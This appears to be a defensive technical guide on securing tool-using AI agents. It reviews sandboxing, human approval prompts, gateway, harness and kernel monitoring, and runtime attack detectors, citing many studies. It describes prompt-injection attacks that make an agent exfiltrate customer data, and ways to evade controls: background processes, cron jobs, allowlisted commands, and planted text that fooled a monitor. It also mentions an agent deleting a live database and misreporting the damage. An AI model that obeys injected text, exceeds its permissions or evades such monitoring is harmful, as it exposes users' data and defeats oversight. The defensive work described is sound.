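The other product let customers build chatbots and give them tools written in Python. The model identified the testers' code as possibly unsafe but ran it anyway. This container also had unrestricted outbound access and held certificates and the addresses of internal services. Files remained in its storage between sessions, so one customer might have been able to read another's.

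In both cases the model's mistake was only the start of the problem. A well-isolated office assistant would have these limits:

- It runs on its own machine or in its own container, with no other data there. Software deletes this environment after each task and creates a new one.
- Its instructions, policies and program files are read-only. Eykholt and colleagues note that a hijacked OpenClaw agent could in theory rewrite its own configuration and turn off its security features.
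- A firewall outside the container allows connections only to an egress list, which here means the mail server, the customer database and the model provider.
- The model provider's account has a daily spending limit, and the mail server limits how many messages the assistant can send in an hour. The second limit also caps how many customers a hijacked assistant can reach before somebody notices.
- Deleting a message moves it to a folder that the assistant can't empty, and changes to a record keep the old version.
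- Backups use a separate account whose credentials the assistant never holds. Staff test that they can restore them, because an agent's own account of the damage may be wrong, as it was when Replit's assistant deleted a live database.

Backups can't undo a data leak, and egress lists don't fully prevent one. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, an injected prompt can still make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible message. The office assistant must send email to do its job, so it also needs the recipient rules in its per-call policy.

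Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, since somebody has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need the network break the isolation. This upkeep is less of a burden for an assistant with three tools than for a coding agent that installs new software every day.

### Why lists of approved commands fail

Many coding agents run a command without asking for permission if its name is on an approved list. The GitHub assistant in the IBM tests had such a list, and its developers left out obviously dangerous commands and banned some risky options. But two common utilities on the list, one for editing text and one for finding files, can also start other programs. The developers blocked one option that does this but missed another that does nearly the same thing.

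The 2026 flaw in Cursor involved a different weakness. It let an attacker misuse pre-approved commands by altering the agent's environment. Commands are approved by name, but what a command does also depends on settings, such as those that determine which other programs it loads.

Users also make their lists too broad. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rules for approving commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules allow anything that runs through Python or a similar language, which in effect allows any program.

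An approved list therefore works better for reducing interruptions than for containing an attacker. The sandbox should be strong enough to contain the agent even if every command on the list turns out to be dangerous. The office assistant doesn't need a command line, so its deployer can leave that tool out.

### Which actions need a person's approval

Meta's Rule of Two calls for human supervision or another reliable check on an agent like the office assistant, but a person doesn't have to approve every action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes three levels: low-risk actions run automatically, medium-risk actions run after a short delay in which the user can cancel them, and high-risk actions wait for approval.

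The office assistant can look up a delivery date automatically. A routine reply to the original sender can wait in the outbox for a few minutes so that someone can cancel it before it is sent. The assistant should need approval to send an attachment, write to a new recipient, email many customers at once or mention payment details. This delay only helps when someone is watching the outbox, so replies written overnight should wait until morning unless they come from a prepared template.

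### What the approver must see

An approval prompt that shows only an agent's next action can hide what makes that action harmful. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hostile note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so the user has no reason to refuse.

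They had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
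| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the last display, a sentence above the buttons stated that the attachment came from the raw invoices and would go to the auditor. Its improvement over the full log is uncertain. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. There is stronger evidence that a short description isn't enough, because people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests even with the best display.

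For the office assistant, the approver should see the complete email, the real recipient address, which records the text draws on and what the user originally asked for. Software should remove hidden characters or make them visible, since the IBM testers put their instructions in text that people couldn't see. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that approval prompts should also state whether the action can be undone. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent tried another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit. A refusal should therefore change what the agent can do, for example by blocking the email's recipient for the rest of the run.

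### How often people approve without checking

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic (an earlier Anthropic post gave 93%). Most requests are probably harmless, so the high rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

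Anthropic used these results to argue for its own automated alternative, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. But an independent study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), also found that people let many unwanted actions through. It had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. When people approved each action separately, they let through about 40% of those seven.

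Testers in Anthropic's study approved the dangerous command 86% of the time, far more often than people approved bad requests in the other two studies. One likely reason is that the command was a single prompt among many harmless ones, while bad requests made up half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study and over a third in Yan's. Bad requests should be even rarer in real use, so people may be even less likely to catch them.

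Some people turn approval off altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to approve the actions involved automatically. In 31 reports, some of them among those 80, the approval prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

### Proposed replies to approval fatigue

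Letting people set rules in advance can reduce the number of approval prompts. Yan tested this with a group who chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The average number of prompts fell from 18 to about 11, but about 60% of the overreaching actions went through, more than with separate approvals. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved most of what the agent asked for. Such rules might work better if an administrator set more of them to "never".

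Another option is to approve a whole plan once, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists among existing approaches. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people read plans more carefully, but it doesn't show that they catch more attacks, because they may reject a plan for being inefficient. Plan approval also works well with CaMeL and plan-then-execute, in which the plan can't change after the person approves it.

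Anthropic's solution replaces most prompts with a second model that reviews each action. This became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' results, so hostile text in a web page can't reach it directly. In the study with 1,053 testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of just 52 real cases where an agent had exceeded its instructions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In the cases it missed, it usually identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

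## Where to place the checks and what each position can see

A runtime control is any mechanism that checks, blocks or records an agent's actions while the agent runs. It works only on actions that pass through the point where it is placed. For example, Progent's rules, approval prompts and Anthropic's reviewing model all check an agent's tool calls. But a script that the agent started earlier can read a file or open a connection without making a tool call, so none of these checks would run.

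### Three positions

A gateway is a checkpoint on the network between the harness and its tools. It receives each request in full, so it can apply a rule to the name of the lookup tool or to the customer's address. However, it receives only the traffic that the deployer routes through it. Many harnesses start some tool servers on their own machine and connect to them directly, and a script can open its own connection to the internet.

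A check in the harness runs just before the harness carries out a tool call and has access to the tool's name, the arguments and the conversation so far. CNCF's *Introducing Prempti* (2026) describes a check of this kind for coding agents, with rules that deny access to folders holding login keys and block commands that download a program and run it immediately. When a call is blocked, the agent gets an explanation it can pass on to the user. Such a check is limited because it evaluates the text of the command. If the agent wrote a script earlier and now asks to run it by name, that text reveals little about what the script will do.

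The kernel is the core of the operating system, and programs depend on it to open files, start other programs and use the network. Linux has a feature called eBPF that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. A monitor there can record what both scripts and the harness do. Much of this activity may be missing from the agent's own logs. The security company Sysdig claims that about seven processes (running programs) are visible from the kernel for every action an agent logs, according to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*. Sysdig sells a product that monitors both.

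Kernel records are hard to interpret on their own because they contain file paths and network addresses, but not the tool call or conversation behind them. They also include activity from unrelated programs on the same machine. A kernel monitor would record both a legitimate reply from the office assistant and an email full of stolen data as an encrypted connection to the company's mail server. A rule about email recipients therefore belongs in the harness or a gateway.

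### Fifteen routes and eight arrangements

In *guardscope*, Toyoda and colleagues list fifteen paths by which an agent's decision can turn into an effect. They compare these with eight arrangements of controls and assign one of three outcomes to most combinations:

- An action is *checked* if it passes a point where a control evaluates it.
- It is *bypassed* if it takes effect without passing any such point.
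- It is *prevented* if something outside the control's policy, such as a firewall, blocks it.

Some combinations depend on how the deployer has connected the parts. For example, a gateway checks a sub-agent's calls only if the sub-agent also uses the gateway. The table gives counts of the outcomes that Toyoda and colleagues derived.

| Arrangement | Checked | Prevented | Depends on the set-up | Bypassed |
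|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for remote tools | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| The same, with a firewall that blocks other outgoing traffic | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| The same, with local tools also routed through the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| The harness's own permission checks | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Those checks plus a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| A policy engine inside the harness | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
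| Kernel control | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Adding a gateway to the harness's own checks gives more detail about some calls but covers no additional path. Five paths escape every arrangement except the kernel control:

- The harness's own code opens a file or a connection directly.
- The agent's code contacts another program on the same machine, which acts on the request or passes it on.
- The agent hands a job to a scheduler or another background service.
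- A process keeps running after its tool call has returned.
- A tool server sends a request back to the harness.

No combination of gateway and harness checks covers these paths. Even a kernel control catches the scheduled job only if the job's eventual actions trigger one of the control's hooks, the points where a monitor attaches to the kernel. The only path a kernel control always misses is a tool that works entirely in the harness's memory and so makes no requests to the kernel, but the harness can check that tool.

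Toyoda and colleagues also sorted existing products into these arrangements, mostly from documentation. Gateways formed the largest group, and ActPlane was the only kernel control. A buyer who compares several gateways may therefore be comparing products that all miss the same activity.

### What the measurements found

*guardscope* is also a testing tool. It replays the same fifteen actions through a real harness, without a language model, so that every run is identical. Before each run, it sends an action that the control must refuse, and continues only if the control refuses it and logs the refusal. Otherwise, a control that hadn't finished starting could appear to have a gap in its coverage. A separate kernel sensor, Tracee, records what the machine did, and *guardscope* compares this record with the control's log.

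One of the tested controls, used as the gateway, was the enforcement module of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. Microsoft (2026) describes the toolkit as the first to address all ten of OWASP's agentic risks. That claim is about kinds of risk, whereas *guardscope* measures which actions reach the control. When the module was placed only in front of the remote tools, it checked only the calls to those tools.

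The kernel control was ActPlane. The table shows the counts for three of the runs.

| Controls | Checked | Prevented | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's module with all tool servers routed through it, plus a firewall | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Microsoft's module plus the harness's own permission checks | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| ActPlane | 7 | 0 | 8 |

The last two rows have the same totals, but their controls checked almost opposite sets of actions. The gateway and harness checked all seven tool calls and missed the eight other actions, which wrote files, started processes, read credentials or opened network connections. ActPlane missed all seven tool calls but checked seven of the other eight actions, allowing six and killing one process. It missed the eighth, a message sent over UDP, a simple network protocol, because of a known gap in its hooks. Together, the two sets of controls should have covered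 fourteen of the fifteen actions, although nobody ran that combination.

ActPlane's result also shows that the figure of thirteen paths is an upper limit. A kernel control could check tool calls only if its hooks covered the channel those calls use. ActPlane failed to load on two other Linux kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried, so a deployer should test it on the exact system in use.

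The fifteen actions tested only four of the fifteen paths: calls to remote tools, calls to local tool servers, direct operations by the harness and direct network connections. The outcomes for the other eleven come from analysis. Of the five paths that only a check in the kernel can see, the runs tested only the harness's direct operations. The analysis is plausible for the other four, since a check that runs at the start of a tool call can't inspect what a process does an hour later. The list of paths came from discussions between the researchers and two AI models and may be incomplete.

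"Checked" also doesn't mean that the control made the right decision, which still depends on its policy.

### Following effects through scripts

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether kernel rules catch violations that checks on tool calls miss. The system attaches labels to processes and files and passes the labels on. For example, a process that reads a password file gets a label, and so does any program it starts or file it writes. A rule can then stop any process with that label from connecting to an outside address, even if the connection comes several steps after the file was read.

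The researchers took 38 rules from real coding projects, such as "run tests before committing", and produced 190 recorded sessions. In 114 of these the agent broke the rule directly, through a script, or through a harmless-looking file containing the forbidden action. ActPlane detected 77% of the violations. Three checks at the tool-call level detected between 34% and 40%, and caught almost none of those hidden in a file. ActPlane also wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 sessions in which the agent obeyed the rule, compared with 24 to 28 for the other three. The researchers designed this test to include indirect routes, so it favours a kernel control.

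In a second test, ActPlane stopped 78 of 106 unsafe actions in simulated office and personal-assistant tasks. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had completed safely without it. The unsafe actions it missed included harmful chat messages and changes made inside a separate database or file service. Such changes matter for the office assistant because the customer database and the mail server are separate services.

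ActPlane slowed a replayed agent session by 1.9% with 32 rules loaded. The highest cost in the tests was 8.4%.

### How AgentSight connects the model to the machine

A kernel record shows that a program sent a file out, and a harness log shows that the model asked to build some software. An investigator needs to know whether one caused the other. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, built a monitor that connects the two:

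1. It attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic on the agent's machine. This lets it read the model's input and output as plain text, without any change to the harness.
2. It records kernel events from the agent's process and all its descendants, such as programs started, files opened and connections made.
3. It links each event to a model response using three clues. The process must descend from the agent, the event should follow the response within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and names in the response, such as a file or web address, should match those in the event.
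4. It gives the combined record to another language model, which looks for actions that don't fit the task.

In one demonstration, an agent had to build a program from source code. The project's instructions sent it to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent then sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the reviewing model gave the record a high attack score. The monitor slowed the agent by 2.9% on average. The demonstration shows that the method can work, but a single staged attack can't establish how often it would miss an attack or raise a false alarm.

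The links are also educated guesses. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentLoupe* that matching by time fails when an action happens hours later, and that a program started by the system's scheduler doesn't descend from the agent.

### A script that outlives its tool call

Suppose the company gives the office assistant a tool that runs short scripts to convert attachments. A hostile email causes the model to add a few lines to one of these scripts.

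1. At 9:00 the model requests the script tool, and the harness runs the script.
2. Two seconds later the script returns "1 file converted". It leaves a second process running in the background.
3. At 9:10 that process opens customers.csv, an export that somebody left on the machine, and sends it to collector.example.

| Position | Recorded at 9:00 | Recorded at 9:10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The script's text if the tool is behind the gateway, otherwise nothing | Nothing |
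| Harness | The script's text, the conversation and the result | Nothing |
| Kernel monitor | A script starting, the files it opened and a second process that kept running | The process opening customers.csv and connecting to an outside address |
| AgentSight | The same events, linked to the model's response | The same events, but too late to match by time |

The harness log shows only that the assistant converted one attachment. The kernel record shows the leak but not which of the morning's emails caused it. AgentSight should still collect the later events because the background process descends from the agent, but it would have to match names, such as the address in the script, to find the model response that caused them.

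The harness had one chance to stop the attack, at 9:00, when it had the script's text. A rule against background processes might have worked if the text was plain, but it would have failed if the tool call had only named a script already saved on the machine.

The attack is harder to trace if the script adds a job to cron, the system's scheduler, instead of leaving a process running. Cron starts the job later, so the job's process does not descend from the agent. To keep the connection, AgentLoupe gives each exchange with the model a label, which passes to every process and file that results. When cron opens the file, the label passes to the new process. In a staged test, AgentLoupe traced a connection made by a cron job back to the model exchange that had created the script.

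*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses similar labels but doesn't read the model's traffic. Its monitor can show that the job came from the agent, but not which request led to it. Its slowdown is smaller, at 0.2% to 3.5%, compared with up to 8% for AgentLoupe. Neither paper measures how often its links are wrong. Labels can also spread to so many files and processes that they stop being informative, as Bao and colleagues acknowledge.

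### Choosing positions for a hosted agent

A hosted agent runs on a cloud provider's managed service, where the deployer usually can't install anything in the kernel. The provider may monitor the environment for the deployer, but coverage varies.

Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a watcher process that runs alongside the agent and looks for signs of attack, such as known malicious programs or a connection that gives an outsider remote control. The watcher can take up to a minute to start, so a short script might finish before data collection begins. It keeps data only about events it classifies as incidents, so if it misses the process at 9:10, the company won't find a record of it there later. Google lists all detectors of this kind as still in preview.

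AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection* describes a service that monitors records of calls to Amazon's cloud services, not processes inside the agent's environment. The service looks for unusual model use, attempts to run up costs and direct prompt injection. Indirect injection, the method used in the hostile email, isn't listed.

The deployer of a hosted agent should therefore rely mainly on the harness and a gateway:

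- Check every tool call in the harness, if the service allows it, and send all remote tools through a gateway.
- Leave out tools that run scripts or commands, because the deployer can't see what they do afterwards.
- Use the provider's network controls to block other outgoing connections. This turns some bypassed actions into prevented ones.
- Turn on logging in the mail system and customer database. These logs show which messages and records the assistant actually touched, whatever route it took.
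- Turn on the provider's threat detection as an extra source of alerts.

Some services fall between hosted and self-run. Tarre (2026), in *Amazon launches runtime instances for Bedrock agents*, reports that several agents can now share a machine managed by Amazon for up to 14 days. In Amazon's example, one agent writes a file and another reads it from the shared disk. A gateway would not record that exchange, so hostile text could pass between the agents unseen. Before using such a service, a deployer should ask whether it can install its own kernel monitor there.

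### Choosing positions for an agent on the company's own machine

Here the deployer can combine harness checks with a kernel monitor, as Toyoda and colleagues recommend. The harness applies the rules about customers and recipients, and the kernel monitor covers activity outside tool calls. A gateway is worth adding when several agents share the same remote tools, because the company can then keep a single set of rules there.

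The agent must not run with administrator rights, since it could then switch the monitor off. The monitor should also send its records to another machine, where a hijacked agent can't delete them.

If the office assistant has only its original three tools, most of the checking happens in the harness. The kernel monitor is still useful because this assistant has no reason to start other programs once it is running, so a new process on its machine would be unusual enough for somebody to look at. That wouldn't be true for a coding agent, which starts hundreds of processes a day.

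The company can use the method from *guardscope* to test whichever controls it chooses. Staff can make a forbidden tool call, start a harmless script that keeps running, schedule a job and open a connection to a test server, then look for each action in the logs. If an action took effect but left no log entry, the test has found a gap. The company should repeat the test after every update to the harness, the monitor or the operating system.

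## Detecting an attack while the agent is running

A control in the right place can record every email the office assistant sends, but the deployer still needs a way to pick out the one that carries stolen data. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that deployers should expect some attacks to succeed and watch for them continuously. In their view, testing before release covers only the attacks that testers thought of, and a filter on a single input or output can't detect an attack spread over several steps. They list signs of fourteen kinds of threat but report no experiments, so evidence about how well detection works must come from other studies.

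Most detectors belong to one of four kinds.

| Detector | Input | Decision | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | One tool call or piece of text | Does it match a listed pattern? | An attacker uses a form that nobody listed |
| Sequence rule | The pending call and earlier events in the same run | Does the call break the rule, given what came before? | The trace lacks an event that the rule depends on |
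| Comparison with normal behaviour | Measurements from many past runs | Is this run unusual enough to report? | New but legitimate work looks like an attack |
| Reviewing model | The task and part of the trace | Does the action look harmful in context? | The model misjudges the action, or hostile text persuades it |

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule might flag any email the office assistant sends to more than 20 recipients. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest comparing a tool's arguments with their usual range. If a payment tool normally handles amounts below $1,000, a much larger payment would trigger an alert. Such rules need almost no computation and always give the same result for the same input.

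Rules about wording are easy to evade. An attacker can put invisible characters between the letters of a forbidden word, though software can catch this by comparing the text before and after removing them. But many of the injections that worked for Nasr and colleagues read like routine office instructions, so a wording rule would have had nothing to match. Rules about actions are harder to evade because, however an attacker words an email, they still have to get the data to an address they control.

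### One trace through a sequence rule

To apply the rule "no outside message after reading a private record", the monitor stores one fact about each run, which is whether the agent has read a private record yet. For example, message 4471 might ask about a delivery and contain a hidden request to forward the customer's record to records@collector.example.

1. The assistant reads message 4471. A stranger's email isn't a private record, so the stored value stays at "no".
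2. The assistant looks up r.osei@example.com, and the tool returns her record. The monitor allows the lookup and changes the value to "yes".
3. The assistant emails Maria a note about the question. The value is "yes", but Maria works for the company, so the monitor lets the email through.
4. The assistant requests an email to records@collector.example. The address is outside the company and the value is "yes", so the monitor blocks the email and raises an alert.

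Unfortunately, the same rule would block the assistant's ordinary work, since a reply to r.osei@example.com is also an outside message after reading a private record. A better version stores whose record the agent read. An email to an outside recipient *r* then breaks the rule if the agent has read the record of some other customer *c*:

send(*r*) ∧ outside(*r*) ∧ ∃*c* (♦ read(*c*) ∧ *c* ≠ *r*)

Here ♦ means "at some earlier point in the run". The rule allows the reply to the customer and blocks the email to the collector. Progent's policy for this message would also block the email, but Progent needs a separate policy for each task, whereas this rule applies unchanged to every run. The rule misses private data that doesn't come from the customer database, such as a password-reset link in the inbox.

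Levine, Lejeail and Mooney, in *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, describe a sequence rule in use at Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software. The rule raises an alert when a session contains both a prompt that looks like attempted data theft and a tool result with sensitive data. They limited the rule to credentials and certain kinds of personal data because email addresses appear constantly in routine work. An alert shows only a possible leak. An investigator needs a further event, such as a connection to an outside address, to establish that the data left.

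### Sequence rules on recorded attacks

Runtime verification means checking a program's events against a precisely stated rule. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied it to runs that the makers of several benchmarks had already recorded. They wrote their rules in a logic that can refer to earlier events, the values in them and the time between them, and checked the recordings with an existing program, MonPoly.

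Five general rules required approval before an agent deleted something, removed a protection, moved money, sent data out or changed a device or setting. They flagged 71.8% of the 483 attacks in STAC, a benchmark that builds attacks from steps that look harmless on their own. On AgentDojo, they flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o and 29.3% of the harmless runs. False alarms were most common in AgentDojo's banking tasks. The rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks there, but also 79.2% of harmless runs, because legitimate banking tasks move money too.

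These results provide little evidence about whether looking at sequences helps. None of the AgentDojo runs contained an approval, so every action of a listed type broke a rule. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a keyword list would have produced the same verdicts, and they consider the five rules suitable for choosing runs for human review but not for blocking.

A rule that used the history did better. Suppose an agent reads the inbox, lists past transactions and sends money. In a harmless run, the money goes to a supplier who appears in the past transactions. In an attack, the agent makes the same three calls, but the account number appears only in the text of an email. The rule flags a transfer to any payee *p* who wasn't in the earlier account data:

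transfer(*p*) ∧ ¬♦ known_payee(*p*)

Compared with flagging every transfer, this rule reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless banking runs, but detection also fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. There were only 25 harmless runs, so the reduction was five false alarms. However, when Kekatos and colleagues pooled 700 harmless runs from many models, the rule removed 75 false alarms.

The history can contain an attacker's text. When the researchers planted one line that looked like an account entry and named the attacker's account, the monitor accepted the payee as known in 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. They then changed the rule to accept a payee only from the response to a lookup that the agent had made. None of the planted lines worked against this version, though an attacker who controls the tool behind the lookup could still defeat it. Without the planted lines, the two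 versions gave identical results, with just as many attacks detected and no extra false alarms, so a buyer who tests a monitor only on ordinary attacks could miss a flaw this serious.

### What the benchmark traces lack

Explicit approvals appeared in none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs, six of the 483 STAC attacks and two of the 571 records in R-Judge, a third benchmark. None of the three benchmarks recorded when each action happened, the system's state before and after it, or whether anyone could undo it. Only 39% of the AgentDojo runs included the identity of a recipient or payee.

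A rule such as "send data out only within 24 hours of consent" therefore can't be tested on these recordings. Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs instead. In those logs, MonPoly correctly allowed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours. The test shows that the logic can express such rules, but not how many real attacks they would catch.

The lack of approvals comes partly from how the benchmarks work. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message and never returns, so they have no chance to approve anything. τ-bench requires agents to get the user's confirmation before changing a booking or an order, and 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contained a clear permission before the change. Ordinary agents can leave usable evidence of approval if their design includes a step for it.

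Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for every event: the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval, session, state before, state after, and a label for how much to trust the source. If a deployer's traces don't record approvals, a rule that requires approval will flag every risky action, including approved ones, as it does on the benchmarks.

### Comparison with normal behaviour

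A baseline is a record of what an agent usually does. For the office assistant, it might show about 200 messages a day, one customer lookup per message and replies that nearly always go to the original sender. Fifty lookups for a single message would stand out, but one stolen record in an otherwise normal reply wouldn't. A baseline is therefore better at catching bulk theft than a careful attack on one customer.

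Baselines for human staff don't suit agents. An older detection system that is working as designed can flag a coding agent as an intruder because it starts dozens of processes. SANS and AWS therefore advise companies to collect at least 30 days of data before tuning their detection rules, beginning with the highest-risk agents. Help Net Security points out that those agents are running during that month. Until the rules are tuned, permission checks on each tool call have to provide most of the protection, since they work from the first day.

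Thirty days of data can also mislead. If an attacker is already stealing records, the monitor will treat the theft as normal. With daily releases, the month would also cover about thirty versions that may behave differently. AWS's *Agentic security* recommends baselines that adapt as the agent changes, but these can also adapt to an attacker who makes slightly more lookups each week. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest measuring drift against a fixed, trusted reference. A deployer can combine the two approaches by updating the baseline only after a known change, such as a new version or product line, and having somebody check the difference.

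Levine and colleagues at Datadog treat unusual behaviour as a reason to investigate and not as evidence of an attack. For example, a sudden rise in token use shouldn't trigger a security alert unless the agent has also broken a policy or taken a risky action.

### A second model that reads the trace

All of these methods have trouble detecting harm that lies in the meaning of a text. On R-Judge, where many of the unsafe records involve bad advice, misinformation or similar harms, the five general rules of Kekatos and colleagues caught only 23.6% of unsafe records. A second language model can read the trace and judge whether an action makes sense for the task, but having it review every action is expensive.

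Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, reduce the cost with a gate, which is ordinary code that selects the actions worth reviewing:

1. The agent requests an action, and the system holds it.
2. The gate checks the action against fixed rules and sequence rules. For example, one rule might select any outgoing transfer after sensitive data has entered the run. If no rule applies, the action goes ahead without review.
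3. If a rule applies, the reviewing model receives the action, the task, the agent's recent history and a description of the rule. It classes the action as benign, suspicious or malicious.
4. One malicious verdict, or three suspicious ones in the same run, makes the system block the action and shut the agent down.

The model that acts as the reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, also wrote the gate's rules and its own instructions by studying mistakes on practice runs. It revised both together over five rounds, and the system kept a revision only if it raised the score

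*J* = TPR − FPR − λ*C*/*C*₀

TPR is the share of harmful runs flagged, FPR is the share of harmless runs flagged, *C* is the number of tokens used per run, and *C*₀ is that number at the start. With λ set to 0.1, cutting token use to zero would count only as much as raising TPR by ten percentage points.

They tested the system on 149 recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of office tasks in which simulated colleagues sometimes press the agent to do something unsafe.

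| Arrangement | Harmful runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Reviews per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Gate before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Gate after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate cut token use by 69% and halved the false alarms, but it lowered the detection rate by about nine percentage points. The full review caught ten harmful runs that the gated review missed. In five of them, the gate skipped the crucial action, including two browser clicks that the trace recorded by number, without the button's text. In the other five, the reviewer examined the action but underestimated its severity.

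The false-positive rate comes from four false alarms in only 68 harmless runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 14%. The same tuned system flagged 24.2% of an earlier set of 33 harmless runs. In 14 of the 59 detections, the model provider's own safety system refused to process the trace, so the reviewer never gave a verdict. The researchers counted each refusal as a detection. Without those 14, the detection rate would be at least 55.6%.

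Zhang, Yang and Xu also describe AgentSentinel, an earlier system that saves money with cached decisions and audit budgets. A cache reuses an earlier verdict when the same question comes up again, and a budget limits how much the system reviews. Both can let attacks through, because a verdict that was right for one email may be wrong for the next, and an attacker could use up the budget with harmless but suspicious-looking requests before starting the real attack.

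Anthropic's reviewer for Claude Code works similarly, except that a model does the initial filtering. According to besthub.dev's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?*, the filter produces a single token and tends to flag too much. A slower check then reasons about whatever the filter flagged. In Anthropic's tests, the two together wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real requests and missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

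### PRISM's layers

*OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) combines several kinds of detector in an add-on for the OpenClaw harness. PRISM runs checks at ten points, including when a message arrives, before and after each tool call, and before a reply goes out. Text rules score everything for signs of injection. If a tool result looks suspicious, PRISM can send it to a reviewing model. This model judges what the agent has just read, unlike Zhang, Yang and Xu's reviewer, which judges the agent's next action.

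PRISM also keeps a running risk score for each session and lowers it over time. As the score rises, PRISM first adds a warning to the model's input, then blocks dangerous tools, and then stops the agent from starting other agents. This can catch an attacker who spreads weak signals over several messages, unless the attacker waits long enough between messages for the score to drop.

Li reports preliminary results on 80 hand-written cases, 44 of them attacks.

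| Configuration | Attacks blocked | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Text rules only | 40.9% | 22.2% |
| Checks at all ten points | 45.5% | 19.4% |
| The same, plus the reviewing model | 54.5% | 13.9% |
| The same, plus a proxy with fixed access rules | 95.5% | 13.9% |

The reviewing model led to four more blocked attacks and two fewer false alarms. Nearly all of the remaining improvement came from 18 cases of forbidden tool use, such as calls made without permission, which the proxy blocked with fixed rules. This suggests that a deployer should set up permission checks before paying for a reviewing model. The high total is weaker evidence of how well PRISM would work in live use, because it depends on how many such cases Li chose to include.

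PRISM's order of checks has a drawback too. If the text rules produce a high enough score, PRISM treats the text as malicious without running the reviewing model. A harmless training document that quotes an attack can therefore stay blocked, although a model might have classified it correctly.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose one session in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 95% of hostile sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In 10,000 sessions, it will catch the one attack 95% of the time and flag about 100 harmless sessions. Fewer than 1% of its alerts are real. In general, if *p* is the share of sessions that are hostile, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of alerts that are real is

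*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.1% raises that share to about 9%, whereas raising detection from 95% to 100% would hardly change it. The scoring formula of Zhang, Yang and Xu gives a percentage point of false alarms the same weight as a percentage point of detection. That suits their test set, where more than half the runs were harmful, but not a company's inbox, where attacks are much rarer.

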